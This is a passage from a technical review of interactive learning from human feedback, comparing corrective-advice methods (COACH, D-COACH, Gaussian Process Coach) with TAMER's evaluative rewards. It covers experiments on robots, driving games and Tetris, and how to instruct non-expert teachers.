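If e is too small, teaching becomes tedious. With e = 0.5, the teacher needs six presses to raise the force by 2 newtons. With e = 0.05, the teacher needs 39, and the pole will fall many times before the last one. If e is too large, the teacher cannot fine-tune the force. With e = 3, the first press adds 1.2 newtons, and alternating between the keys makes the force jump back and forth by about 0.8 newtons without settling on the value in between.

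In their 2018 experiments, Celemin and colleagues first set e to half the range of the action, then adjusted it for each task. They consider e easy to tune because doubling it doubles every change. But the designer has to tune it before a non-expert teacher starts, and a teacher who finds the agent sluggish or jumpy can't tell whether e or the advice is the cause.

For a force between −3 and 3 newtons, half the range would be 3, which is too coarse, as the example shows. Real agents have many features, though, and most are only partly active at any moment, so each correction changes the force less. Suppose a state has the features (0.8, 0.2), and a correction arrives with α = 0.4 and e = 0.5. The weights change by 0.2 × (0.8, 0.2) = (0.16, 0.04), so the force in this state rises by 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.136 newtons instead of 0.20. In a neighbouring state with the features (0.2, 0.8),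 it rises by 0.064 newtons.

As in TAMER, this spillover saves the teacher work, but it can also change the force in a neighbouring state where it was already right. How far a correction spreads depends on the features. For the cart-pole task, Celemin and colleagues placed four overlapping bumps along each of the four state variables, which combined to give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 features.

### Late corrections and awkward controls

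COACH uses TAMER's method for handling the teacher's delay. The agent replaces f with the credit-weighted mixture of recent features when it updates both the advice model and the policy. According to Celemin and colleagues, an agent that acts only about once per second may not need this correction.

Suppose one feature is active while the pole leans left and another while it leans right. The teacher presses "increase" just after the pole has swung from left to right, and the credits add up to 0.75 for the left-leaning steps and 0.25 for the right-leaning ones. With the settings from the worked example, H for the mixture (0.75, 0.25) rises from 0 to 0.3 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.1875, so α is 0.2875. The force rises by about 0.11 newtons for a left-leaning pole and 0.04 for a right-leaning one. Without the credits, it would have risen by 0.20 newtons for a right-leaning pole only, where the teacher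 may have wanted a decrease.

A teacher may also see what is wrong without knowing which control to change. For example, someone watching a robot arm can see that its hand should be further left, but may not know which joints should turn. Celemin and colleagues solve this with inverse kinematics, the calculation of the joint angles that put a hand in a given place. When the teacher signals "left", the program computes where the hand is, shifts that position by α·e to the left, and works out the joint angles for the new position. It then uses the difference between these angles and the current ones as the error for the joints.

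One experiment tested corrections to a simulated arm's movements as it wrote letters. Five people, three engineers and two with a social science background, first drew each of six letters five times with a pen, and the arm learned an average path from their drawings. The participants then watched the arm write and corrected it during five runs, using two keys for each direction of movement. These corrections reduced the distance between the arm's letter and the reference letter by about 80%, mostly in the first run. Five additional drawings reduced it by only about 40%.

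The letter task suited corrective advice unusually well because the reference letter was on the screen, so the teacher could always see which way the line should move. The task also involved almost no dynamics. In harder tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup, the researchers combined COACH with policy search, a type of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy's weights directly.

### Teaching humanoid robots to dribble

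COACH has also had a practical test in robot football. In *Interactive Machine Learning Applied to Dribble a Ball in Soccer*, Celemin, Perez and colleagues describe how the University of Chile's team used it to prepare two-legged humanoid robots for RoboCup, an international robotics competition. A robot dribbles by walking into the ball, so it has to keep choosing its forward, sideways and turning speeds. It bases these choices on its distance and angle to the ball and its alignment with the direction the ball should go.

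The team used a teachable system because students joined for short periods and often had to adjust software whose creators had left, and because every change to the walking software meant retuning the dribbling. With COACH, a student could put the ball and the robot in various positions, watch the robot dribble, and correct its speeds without knowing how the controller worked.

The policy in this case was a fuzzy controller, a set of overlapping rules that blend into one another. To apply COACH to such a policy, the program replaces f in the update with the derivative of the action with respect to each adjustable number, or how much the action changes when that number changes. For the linear policy, this derivative is f.

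Celemin and colleagues compared the new controller with the team's 2014 version, which had learned through reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm. From the same starting positions, robots with the new controller took 12% less time to bring the ball to the target. They spent half as much time out of possession and walked half as much extra distance. The researchers had also redesigned the controller, which no longer treated lining up with the ball and pushing it as separate tasks, so the improvement may not be due to COACH alone.

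The match results are more striking but harder to interpret, because opponents and other parts of the robots' software presumably also changed between 2013 and 2016. In 2013, when the team had no dribbling behaviour, it scored fewer goals and conceded more than in later years. With the 2014 controller, it scored 50% more goals per match than in 2013 and conceded 15% fewer. With the new system, in 2015 and 2016, it scored about 120% more than in 2013, conceded about 55% fewer and reached the semifinals both times. Dribbling clearly mattered to the team's success, as 65% of its goals in 2016 came from dribbling plays.

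COACH was also useful for correcting specific faults in a trained behaviour. A separate part of the software chose the dribble direction, and it learned mainly from examples in which a user had marked the best direction for a given arrangement of players. Near the goal line, the robot tended to head straight for the goal from the side, where scoring is difficult. A user corrected the direction in those positions only, and the robot learned to bring the ball round to the front of the goal. Its behaviour elsewhere stayed as good as before, and nobody had to collect a new set of examples.

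### D-COACH: learning from camera images

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Learning* that methods like COACH are intended for non-expert teachers, but an expert still has to hand-design good features to describe the state before teaching can start. With camera images, this is as impractical as it was for the linear version of TAMER.

D-COACH, which Pérez-Dattari and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the linear policy with a neural network. When the teacher corrects an action a, the program computes the label a + h·e and trains the network to output it in the current state. If the agent steers at −0.3 and the teacher signals "more to the right" (h = 1), then with e = 1, the value used in all the 2018 experiments, the label is 0.7. Each training step moves the network's output only part of the way to the label.

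The program also stores the state and the label in a replay buffer. It trains the network on a random selection from the buffer after every correction and every ten time steps, even if the teacher is silent. A key press in D-COACH can therefore keep changing the policy while its label is in the buffer, whereas in the original COACH it changes the policy only once. The buffer held the latest 200 corrections for the cart-pole task and the latest 1,000 for a driving game.

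The replay buffer takes the place of the advice model, since both use past corrections to modify the effect of new ones. But they don't do so in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network always settles on the average of the labels stored for a state, that e = 1, and that the action starts at 0. The teacher alternates between "increase" and "decrease":

- "Increase" creates the label 1, and the action moves to 1.
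- "Decrease" creates the label 0, and the action moves to the average, 0.5.
- "Increase" creates the label 1.5, and the action moves to 0.83.
- "Decrease" creates the label −0.17, and the action moves to 0.58.

The changes shrink from 1 to ½, ⅓ and ¼, so the teacher can settle on a value, much as with the advice model. But if the teacher pressed "increase" every time, the action would move to 1, 1.5 and 1.83, and the changes would shrink just as fast, whereas COACH would make them grow. A real network lies somewhere between these cases because it also trains on the newest label separately, but old labels can still slow the agent when the teacher wants a large change.

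The published D-COACH procedure has no credit assignment for delayed signals either, and attaches each correction to the current time step. The driving game runs at about 20 steps per second, so if a teacher takes 0.3 seconds to react, the correction is attached to an image about six frames after the one that prompted it. This probably does little harm on a road, where successive images look alike and a bend lasts for a while, but it could matter more in a task with sudden changes.

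#### One key, several controls

In the original COACH, each correction affects only one control, which Pérez-Dattari and colleagues call decoupled training. They also tried coupled training, in which one key corrects several controls at once. In *Car Racing*, a simulated driving game viewed from above, the action consists of steering, acceleration and braking, and the human teachers used four keys. "Forward" meant more acceleration and less braking, and "back" meant the opposite. "Left" and "right" corrected the steering and also meant less acceleration, which is usually sensible in a bend. The researchers found this helpful for human teachers, who would otherwise have needed six keys. However, coupling builds the designer's ideas about driving into the feedback. A teacher who wants the car to turn left without slowing down has to press "left" and then cancel the reduction in acceleration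 with "forward", which also reduces the braking.

#### Learning to see

Like Deep TAMER, the 2018 version of D-COACH used an autoencoder trained and frozen beforehand. This required collecting images from the task before teaching could begin, and the frozen layers could not adapt if the environment changed.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) removed the separate preparation in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*. In their enhanced D-COACH, the autoencoder and the policy share the image-processing layers and learn at the same time. The network learns to reproduce the images stored with the teacher's corrections and to predict the corrected actions. Once it reproduces the images accurately enough, the program freezes the shared layers, then unfreezes them if the agent reaches places that look unfamiliar.

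### What the D-COACH experiments found

Many of the experiments used simulated teachers, programs that compare the agent's action with that of an already trained policy and signal "increase" or "decrease" accordingly. In the 2018 experiments, the simulated teacher gave a correction at 60% of the time steps at first, and less often as training went on. In Car Racing, it started at about 12 corrections per second, and the rate would have taken more than half an hour to halve. No one could press a key that often, although a person can hold one down. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the algorithm uses plentiful advice than of how much a human teacher could achieve.

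Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used the simulated teacher to test the replay buffer under controlled conditions. They made some of the advice wrong by reversing at least one of its signals. In both the cart-pole task and Car Racing, agents with a replay buffer learned more from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than agents without one learned from perfect advice. A network that used each correction only once was apparently missing most of the correction's value.

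With human teachers, D-COACH still beat the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG, but did less well than with an error-free simulated teacher. The strongest result came from a single experienced teacher, who trained a Car Racing agent for about 75 minutes. A beginner might not have done as well. In twenty evaluations of 100 random tracks each, the agent averaged 903 points, with individual evaluations ranging from 895 to 909. The task counts as solved at 900. Published scores for reinforcement learning methods at the time ranged from 343 to 906, and most were below 850, so the agent was about as good as the best of them.

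The 2018 study's wheeled robot, the Duckiebot, drove for up to 30 seconds at a time, first with both lanes available and then in the right lane only. In both cases a human teacher quickly taught it to drive properly. As expected, it drove faster when it could use both lanes.

#### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 study used Car Racing again, along with a simulated and a real Duckiebot. The researchers used simulated teachers to test which parts of the enhanced version were necessary. In Car Racing, an agent that learned from corrections alone, without having to reproduce the images, reached less than half the score of the complete version after 20 minutes. On the Duckiebot track, it eventually drove as well as the complete version but took about five times as long to get close to that level. Freezing the shared layers also helped in Car Racing, where an agent that never froze them began to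 lose its skill after about 10 minutes. Freezing them made no visible difference on the Duckiebot track.

DDPG didn't improve at all in the first 20 minutes of either task. This is a fair comparison for someone who wants to train a real robot in an afternoon, and the researchers ran the simulations at normal speed for that reason. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning would reach D-COACH's level after hundreds or thousands of episodes, which a fast simulator can provide, so the result doesn't show that D-COACH would perform better in the long run.

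Ten people aged 20 to 27 then taught both versions of D-COACH with the arrow keys, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. The enhanced version reduced the time they needed by about 45% in Car Racing and more than 80% on the Duckiebot track. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping the initial recording of images, which took longer than teaching the enhanced version to its highest level of performance. Once teaching began, the two versions improved at almost the same rate. The comparison excludes the computing time for training the autoencoder in advance, so the full saving was larger.

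In later tests on real robots, an experienced teacher trained a Duckiebot from scratch in six minutes. A three-joint robot arm, using an overhead camera, learned to push an object out of its workspace and to follow an object with its hand, each within 20 minutes. In the object-following task, the distance between hand and object, averaged over seven 15-minute sessions, decreased steadily. The researchers didn't test any other method on these robots, so the results show that the approach works on real hardware but not how much better it is than the alternatives.

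### Step sizes from uncertainty

D-COACH dropped the advice model so that it could replace the hand-made features with neural networks. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) introduced Gaussian Process Coach (GPC), which also removes the hand-made features but keeps the advice model. GPC uses Gaussian processes for both the policy and the advice model. A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored examples. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the uncertainty is high when no stored example resembles the new case.

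GPC needs no error magnitude e, because it uses these uncertainties to decide how far to move:

step = uncertainty of the policy + uncertainty of the advice model + a small constant

The policy's uncertainty is high in states where the teacher has given little advice, so early corrections have a large effect. The advice model in GPC takes both the state and the action as input. If the teacher keeps asking for more force, each correction takes the agent to a force that the teacher has not yet commented on, so the uncertainty stays high and the steps stay large. If the teacher alternates between asking for more and less force, the agent returns to forces that have already received advice, and the steps become smaller. After each correction, the program stores the new action and, where the policy is already fairly certain, deletes the most similar old example so that the policy doesn't move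 back toward the old action.

In tests with simulated teachers, GPC learned faster than COACH at the start of both a pendulum task and the cart-pole task. Wout and colleagues suspect that COACH's advice model, H, slowed its start on the cart-pole, since H begins near zero and keeps the first steps small. The largest difference was in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. COACH learned almost nothing there because its features depended on 24 numbers that the researchers had to set by hand and could not get right. GPC also has settings that the researchers chose separately for each task, but these required much less knowledge of the state.

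GPC can also prompt the teacher for advice when the advice model is uncertain about the current action, since advice is most useful then. In the cart-pole task, these prompts sped up learning, and combining them with the adaptive step size worked best. Wout and colleagues tested the prompts only with simulated teachers, which always answer and can't get annoyed.

Four people between 20 and 30 taught agents through both methods without knowing which one they were using. Each person did two practice runs and two recorded runs for every combination of method and task. In the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, agents reached the maximum performance with either method, and the differences in speed were too small to be meaningful with so few runs. COACH's weakness with wrong advice, obvious with simulated teachers, didn't appear. The researchers noticed that people adapted to the agent by giving several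 more corrections when one had too little effect. In Lunar Lander, the teachers' persistence didn't make up for COACH's poor features, and only the GPC agents learned to land well.

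## Choosing between reward and corrective advice

The choice between TAMER and COACH depends on what the teacher knows, what actions the agent can take and how many controls it has.

| | TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the teacher must know | Whether the behaviour was good | Which way the action should change |
| What one signal tells the agent | How good this action was in this state | On which side of this action the better ones lie |
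| Action types | Discrete, or continuous with an actor-critic extension | Continuous |
| What the agent learns | A reward model, which scores every action | A policy, which outputs one action |
| Exploration | Disapproval drives the agent to try something else, and the designer can add random actions | The teacher's corrections lead the agent to new actions |
| Several action dimensions | One signal covers them all without showing which was at fault | Each dimension gets its own correction, so the teacher must know which to correct |

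### How far one signal narrows the search

Suppose the cart can push with any force from −3 to 3 newtons in steps of 0.1, giving 61 possible forces. If the agent pushes with 1 newton and the teacher presses "bad", that signal alone rules out one force and leaves 60. Pressing "less" instead rules out 1 newton and everything above it, which leaves 40.

An agent that always tried the middle of the remaining range would find the best force after at most five corrections, while one that ruled out a single force at a time could need 60 presses of "bad".

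Neither method searches like this. TAMER's reward model spreads disapproval to similar forces, so the agent doesn't have to try each one, and the teacher can also say "good" when the force is close enough. COACH takes a step that the teacher can reverse instead of cutting the range in half, because then a single mistaken "less" would permanently exclude the best force. The actual gap is therefore much smaller than 60 to 5, but has the same cause.

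The cause is clearer when information is measured in bits, its standard unit. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* counts one bit for a yes-or-no judgement and three bits for a recommendation among eight actions. By that count, "less" also carries only one bit. But a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If each of the 61 forces is equally likely to be the best, the answer to "is this the best one?" carries about 0.12 bits, because it will almost certainly be no. The answer to "is the best one higher or lower?", asked in the middle of the range, carries about one bit.

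The gap widens with more controls. Three controls with 61 settings each have 226,981 combinations, and "bad" doesn't show which control was wrong. If the best setting of each control didn't depend on the others, a teacher could correct them one at a time, halving the remaining settings with each correction, and would need at most 15 corrections. But in a car the right steering angle depends on the speed, so a teacher who fixes the acceleration may have to correct the steering again.

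### One action or a score for every action

TAMER has an advantage when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a wheeled robot is heading for a box and could pass it on either side. TAMER's reward model can give high scores to steering left and steering right, and a low score to going straight. A COACH policy outputs a single steering angle, so if the teacher presses "left" on one run and "right" on the next, the corrections cancel out and the robot drives into the box. With COACH, the teacher therefore has to pick one side and keep to it.

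If the best action is unavailable, for instance because a motor has failed, a TAMER agent can also use its scores to pick the next-best action, while a COACH agent has no ranked alternatives.

### COACH against other methods and human operators

Celemin and Ruiz del Solar (2019), in *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback*, tested COACH on four well-known learning problems against other interactive learning methods, classical reinforcement learning, and people operating the system themselves. They report that COACH learned faster and reached better final performance than every alternative in all the experiments.

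This is good evidence that COACH works on the problems it was designed for, but weaker evidence that corrective advice is a better signal than reward, because the problems had continuous actions, where COACH works best and TAMER needs an extension.

When researchers compare two complete methods, the result depends on everything that differs between them, including their features, their step sizes and how carefully each was tuned. In Lunar Lander, for example, poor hand-made features held COACH back, while GPC learned to land well from the same corrective signal. Wout and colleagues conclude that the need for hand-made features limits COACH to "simple and confined problems". A well-designed TAMER agent might have beaten COACH on that task, but we would have learned almost nothing about the two signals from that result. A clean test would keep the task, the features and the tuning effort the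 same, and change only whether the trainer's keys give reward or corrective advice.

Wout and colleagues consider corrective advice more intuitive than evaluative feedback and better suited to large problems. For the second claim, they cite a 2011 experiment by Halit Suay and Sonia Chernova. But Najar and Chetouani classify the signal in that experiment as guidance, in which the teacher limits the actions the agent can choose from next. The experiment supports giving the agent more than evaluative feedback, although it didn't test the kind of corrections COACH uses.

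In experiments on combining COACH with reinforcement learning, Celemin's group found that agents taught through corrections scored higher than people who controlled the same systems by hand. In the cart-pole task, an agent could earn up to one point per time step for keeping the pole up and the cart near the centre, for up to 5,000 steps. Human operators scored about 249 in their best attempts, while agents that people taught through corrections scored about 4,576. The group also used a real motorised pendulum, which the motor had to swing up from below and then balance. Human operators never balanced it and scored about 68 out of a possible 500, while the taught agents scored about 391.

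An operator's slow reactions spoil every push, but a teacher who reacts late can watch the next attempt and correct it again. The result therefore strongly supports teaching an agent instead of operating it. It doesn't favour corrections over rewards, because TAMER has the same advantage. Most of the Bowling agents trained through Deep TAMER eventually played better than their teachers.

### A trial of judging against advising

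*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to isolating the effect of the type of advice, because the task and the underlying learning algorithm stayed the same while the advice changed. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning taught an agent to drive in Mountain Car. Ten gave evaluative advice, a yes or a no to the agent's last action. The other ten gave informative advice, telling the agent to go left or right next.

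The agent was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that still received the task reward. A yes added 1 to that reward and a no subtracted 1. If a student recommended a direction, the agent took it. At each step the students had half a second to press a key, and they could lengthen or shorten that time by 25%. Before they started, they had a five-minute introduction that covered how to solve the task. Each student taught one agent, once, and stopped when they thought it had learned or they got tired.

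| Measure | Students giving action advice, compared with those judging | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of signals | Almost twice as high | 0.00000000002 |
| Number of steps with a signal | More than twice as high | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a signal | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Rating of how well the agent followed advice | Higher | 0.115 |
| Rating of own understanding before teaching | Lower | 0.054 |

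The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the kind of signal had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The researchers in this trial set the limit at 0.1146, citing the small number of participants, which is exactly the p-value of the weakest result they count as significant. Only the first two differences are significant by the usual standard.

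The researchers conclude that people who give corrective advice are willing to help for longer than people who give reward, but the evidence is thin. Advisers gave signals on more steps. However, the length of an episode depends on how well the agent is doing, so the researchers argue that the share of steps with a signal is a better measure of engagement, and the difference in that share is not statistically significant. Most students in both groups said afterwards that they were happy with the amount of time they had spent.

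#### Why the judgements were so inaccurate

The difference in accuracy is too large to be luck. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the judges must have been right only about half the time, even though they had just heard how to solve the task. That is roughly the accuracy they would have achieved by pressing the two keys at random.

The researchers attribute this to delay. In Mountain Car, the best direction stays the same for many steps in a row, so "left" is usually still correct if it arrives a step late. A late "no" is much more harmful, because an untrained agent changes its action almost at random and the judgement is often applied to a different action from the one the student meant. The errors fit this explanation, since the advisers' mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the judges' mistakes were scattered everywhere.

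If delay is the cause, the trial is weaker evidence against TAMER than it seems. TAMER's credit assignment is designed for late signals, and the agent in the trial had no such mechanism. A TAMER agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction should also switch actions less often than an untrained agent acting at random. The trial is better read as evidence against crediting raw approval to the agent's most recent action.

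#### Why action advice isn't corrective advice

The trial also shouldn't count as evidence for COACH, because COACH doesn't use signals like "go left". Najar and Chetouani call such a signal a contextual instruction. It names the next action, so its meaning doesn't depend on what the agent has just done, whereas COACH's "more" and "less" are relative to the action the agent took.

A late correction is still right if the agent's current action needs a change in the same direction. Suppose the best force is 1.75 newtons, and a person says "more" in response to a push of 1 newton. If the agent is pushing with 1.2 newtons by the time the advice arrives, "more" is still correct, but if it is pushing with 1.9, "more" is wrong. Late corrections should therefore remain useful while the action is far from the best one and changes smoothly, but they can be wrong during fine-tuning.

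The advisers could also see their advice take effect at once, because the agent obeyed it and they controlled the car for as long as they kept pressing keys. This may be why they rated the agent as better at following advice. A COACH teacher has to wait until a similar state comes up again, and even then sees only a partial change.

#### Other comparisons of advice and approval

Kircher (2019), in *Learning from Human Feedback*, built a common framework for several interactive learning methods, including TAMER, and tested combinations of them. The studies with real people used Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and a taxi-like grid world with holes to avoid. In most of these experiments, suggesting actions worked better than judging them. Because the methods shared a framework, the comparison is less affected by differences between unrelated programs. But the advice was again a suggested action,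 so the result supports the finding from the twenty students more than it supports COACH.

A third piece of evidence, a 2013 experiment by Shane Griffith and colleagues with simulated teachers, compared ways of interpreting approval, so it can't settle which signal a teacher should give. Griffith's method, Advise, takes "right" and "wrong" labels like TAMER's and treats them as evidence about which action is best, instead of converting them into reward. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* cites the experiment as showing that agents learn faster from recommended actions than from evaluation, but Najar and Chetouani correctly list Griffith's work under evaluative feedback.

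### Which signal people prefer to give

No student in the Mountain Car trial used both signals, so the trial couldn't show which one students preferred. Giving reward may be easier to understand than giving corrective advice. Before teaching, students who were about to give reward rated their understanding of the task higher than those who were about to give advice, although their introductions differed only in how to use the keys. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and had disappeared by the end.

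Older evidence suggests that people want to guide an agent as well as evaluate it. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach an agent in a simulated kitchen through reward. They argued that people used the reward partly as guidance, responding to what the agent was about to do as well as to what it had done. According to Wout and colleagues, this preference for guiding helped lead to COACH.

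That behaviour can cause problems for TAMER, which assigns feedback to earlier steps. If a teacher sees the cart starting to turn back and presses "good" to encourage the push that should come next, the praise may go to the mistake that the cart is recovering from.

But COACH may not give such teachers what they want either. Someone who tries to say "now go to the oven" wants to give an instruction about the future, whereas COACH lets them say that the last movement should have been a bit further to the left. COACH's developers state that people like correcting actions more than evaluating them. That may be true, but a preference for guidance over judgement isn't direct evidence for it. A direct test would let the same people use both sets of keys and ask which they prefer.

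People also like to praise. In the Mountain Car trial, an average of 66% of each student's judgements were positive. The lowest share for any student was 57%, and at least one student never pressed "no". This hinders a TAMER agent that relies on disapproval to try new actions. COACH avoids the problem because it has no key for praise, though teachers who enjoy encouraging the agent may miss having one.

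### Matching the method to the task

#### The teacher can see the problem but not the solution

TAMER suits a teacher who can tell that something is wrong but not what to correct. For example, a passenger may find a ride uncomfortable without knowing whether the driver is braking too late or steering too sharply. The drawback is that the agent then has to work out what to change itself.

Some faults have no single direction. If the cart jerks back and forth because it overreacts to every small tilt, its pushes are alternately too strong to the right and to the left. A COACH teacher would have to alternate between the keys in time with the cart, while a TAMER teacher can keep pressing "bad" until the jerking stops. However, the TAMER agent can only learn to avoid jerking if the state and action features distinguish a jerky push from a smooth one.

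#### The actions are discrete

TAMER is the natural choice when the actions have no order, as in Tetris. For ordered settings, such as the five speeds of a fan, a designer could use COACH and round the policy's output to the nearest whole number. Each correction then has to change the output enough for the teacher to notice an effect. If the output is 2 and each correction adds 0.2, the fan speeds up only at the third correction, and by then the teacher may think the corrections aren't working.

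#### The agent has many joints

Corrections are more informative than rewards when there are many controls, but only if the teacher knows which one to correct. In one experiment by Celemin's group, people directly corrected the three joint angles of a real robot arm while watching how far its hand was from a target. This is manageable with three joints, but twenty would require forty keys and a good understanding of how the joints work together.

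COACH is still a good option if the teacher can correct the position of the hand and leave the joints to inverse kinematics. If that isn't possible, for example because the teacher is judging whether a walking robot looks stable, approval is easier to give than corrections. Learning is still hard, though, because TAMER has to work out which of the twenty joints caused the "bad" rating. The successes described so far involved far fewer controls.

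#### The right direction is not intuitive

To make a reversing trailer go left, the driver first has to turn the steering wheel to the right. A teacher who has never done this will confidently press the wrong key every time. Such consistent errors are worse for COACH than occasional slips, because its steps grow while the advice stays the same, so the agent would get worse at an increasing rate. With TAMER, the same teacher can press "bad" as soon as the trailer starts to swing the wrong way.

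If a control is always reversed, like the tiller of a boat, swapping the two keys is enough. If the control's direction depends on the situation, the designer needs a model of how the system moves. Celemin's group used one for the motorised pendulum, whose motor was too weak to lift it without first swinging it back and forth. Teachers used the arrow keys to show where the pendulum should have moved, and the program translated that into more or less voltage.

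#### It is not clear what the teacher knows

Before building anything, a designer can check whether the intended teachers can give corrective advice by showing a few of them short clips of the agent making mistakes and asking which way the control should have moved. If they answer quickly and mostly correctly, COACH will make good use of their knowledge. If they agree that the agent did badly but disagree about the direction, TAMER is the safer choice.

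An interface can also accept both signals. Celemin and Ruiz del Solar built one that uses a camera to recognise five hand gestures: one for each direction of correction, one for reward, one for punishment, and a neutral one for no feedback. It misclassified about 9% of the images in their tests, so a keyboard is still more dependable for finding out which signal suits a teacher.

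## Instructing non-expert teachers and measuring their results

Researchers describe the teachers in these studies as non-experts, which can mean that they cannot program, know nothing about machine learning, or have no skill at the task. In *InterPReT* (2026), which had laypeople train a driving agent, 29 of the 34 participants reported little or no experience in developing AI algorithms. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of people correcting a robot, instead asked participants two questions about robotics and excluded only the one person who chose the highest rating on both, so someone with years of experience could still count as a non-expert.

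Programming skill hardly helps a teacher who only has two keys to press. Knowing some machine learning might help, because the teacher can guess why a key press changed so little. To give the right signals, the teacher has to know the task. A nurse teaching a robot to pass instruments knows the task but nothing about the algorithm, while the reverse is true of a software engineer teaching the same robot. If a study labels both as non-experts, or both as experts, one's results can't be used to predict how the other would do.

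Teachers must be able to judge how well the agent is doing the task, even if they can't do it well themselves. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had museum visitors train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and had to discard the data of three who had never played the game and couldn't tell whether Mario was doing well. It therefore helps to ask teachers separate questions about whether they can program, what they know about machine learning, and how often they have done the task or watched others do it.

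### What to tell the teacher

Without instructions, people try to teach in ways the agent cannot use. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 online participants six clips of robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included approval, disapproval and corrections such as slowing the arm down. But people also wanted to demonstrate the task, give the robot a map, fit it with a better hand or remove some of the vases it kept hitting. Some chose to say nothing so that the robot could work things out alone. The participants could not intervene, so what they said they would do may differ from what they would do with a live robot and two keys.

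Teachers therefore need to be told what the keys mean and what they can't express. A TAMER teacher needs to know that a key press is feedback on what the agent has just done, not an instruction for what to do next, and that the agent learns nothing when no key is pressed. A COACH teacher needs to know that a large change may take several presses, and that there is no key for praise. Both need to know what counts as doing well. But explaining the task does not guarantee good signals, as the students who judged the Mountain Car agent showed.

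Small changes in wording may also affect how much feedback teachers give. In the first of two Tetris experiments reported in *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues told teachers to press a key if the agent "has made" a good or bad move. In the second, they told teachers to press it "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent. Under otherwise nearly identical conditions, teachers gave less feedback in the second experiment, as the researchers had intended. A designer who wants frequent feedback should ask teachers to judge every action.

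### Practice and speed

Practice lets people learn the keys before their mistakes affect the agent being evaluated. In *BlenDAgger*, participants first practised with the control device, then did the task twice by full remote control and twice with each of the two correction methods being compared. Li and colleagues gave their museum visitors no practice because they feared people would tire of making facial expressions at the screen. Researchers should discard the agent used for practice and report any practice time in the results.

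The agent's speed affects how well the teacher can keep up and how precisely a signal can be matched to an action. In the Mountain Car example, the agent acted every 0.15 seconds and had to spread each signal over three or four actions. At one action every 0.6 seconds, it would spread each signal over only one or two. But the slower agent would take 1,000 actions in ten minutes instead of 4,000, so the teacher would see fewer situations.

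Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues tried a compromise in *A Need for Speed* (2016), using a virtual dog that moved slowly when it was unsure what to do and sped up as it became more confident. Moving slowly showed the trainer where help was needed and left time to give it. According to GeekWire's *Virtual robot dog software*, this approach gave the best overall combination of training accuracy and training time. Some tasks can't be slowed down, such as balancing a real pole, which falls at its own speed. In those tasks, the teacher can at least judge one short attempt at a time.

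Teachers don't necessarily want a very fast response. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* recommends a short delay before the agent responds to advice. It lists response speed and how reliably the agent follows advice among the features that most affect teachers' satisfaction.

### Do teachers try harder if they know they are teaching?

Knox and colleagues suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback as soon as the agent was good enough. If so, a designer might get better agents by not telling people they were teaching. They told 27 students that a TAMER agent would learn from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. Both groups were in fact training a live agent to play Tetris.

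The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. For both feedback and performance, it was more than four to one in favour of no difference over a standard range of possible differences, so there seems to be no reason to deceive the teacher.

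Their second experiment changed the agent's behaviour instead. It involved 79 students in three groups:

- For 19 students, the agent always chose the placement with the highest predicted reward.
- For 30, the agent chose worse placements when the student's feedback became less frequent.
- For the other 30, the agent also misbehaved, but in response to the feedback of a student in the group above, so the misbehaviour had nothing to do with its own teacher.

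The agent reacted very quickly to a lack of feedback. It calculated the frequency of feedback as a weighted average in which each time step counted for a fifth as much as the one after it. If a student had been responding to every piece and then missed one, the frequency fell from 1 to 0.2. When the frequency was low, the agent often chose its second-best option, a mediocre one or even the worst instead of its best.

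The researchers thought a misbehaving agent would get more attention and so learn more. Across all the students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. When every agent was tested afterwards with the misbehaviour switched off, those that had never misbehaved played significantly better than those in either of the other groups. Misbehaviour seemed to attract more feedback only among students whose agents could regularly clear more than 10 lines, but that comparison had 10 to 16 people per group and fell short of the usual standard of significance.

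The researchers conclude that misbehaviour increases feedback, but they have stronger evidence that it harms the agent's performance. They offer two explanations for the harm. Feedback on bad placements may teach the agent to tell poor options from terrible ones, when it needs to tell the best from the second-best. Or frustrated teachers may have given worse feedback. The researchers suggest testing this by replacing all the human feedback on the recorded placements with feedback from one fixed rule, then training the agents again. If the agents that had misbehaved still did worse, the placements would be the cause.

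### What to show on the screen

An agent can also give the teacher information without playing badly. For *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues put a Tetris agent online and let people train it as often as they liked for a week. They recruited 70 people and analysed data from 51. Sixteen saw the ordinary screen, and another 16 also saw a bar graph of the lines cleared in each game so far. The remaining 19 saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current state was unlike any in which the teacher had given feedback.

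| | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
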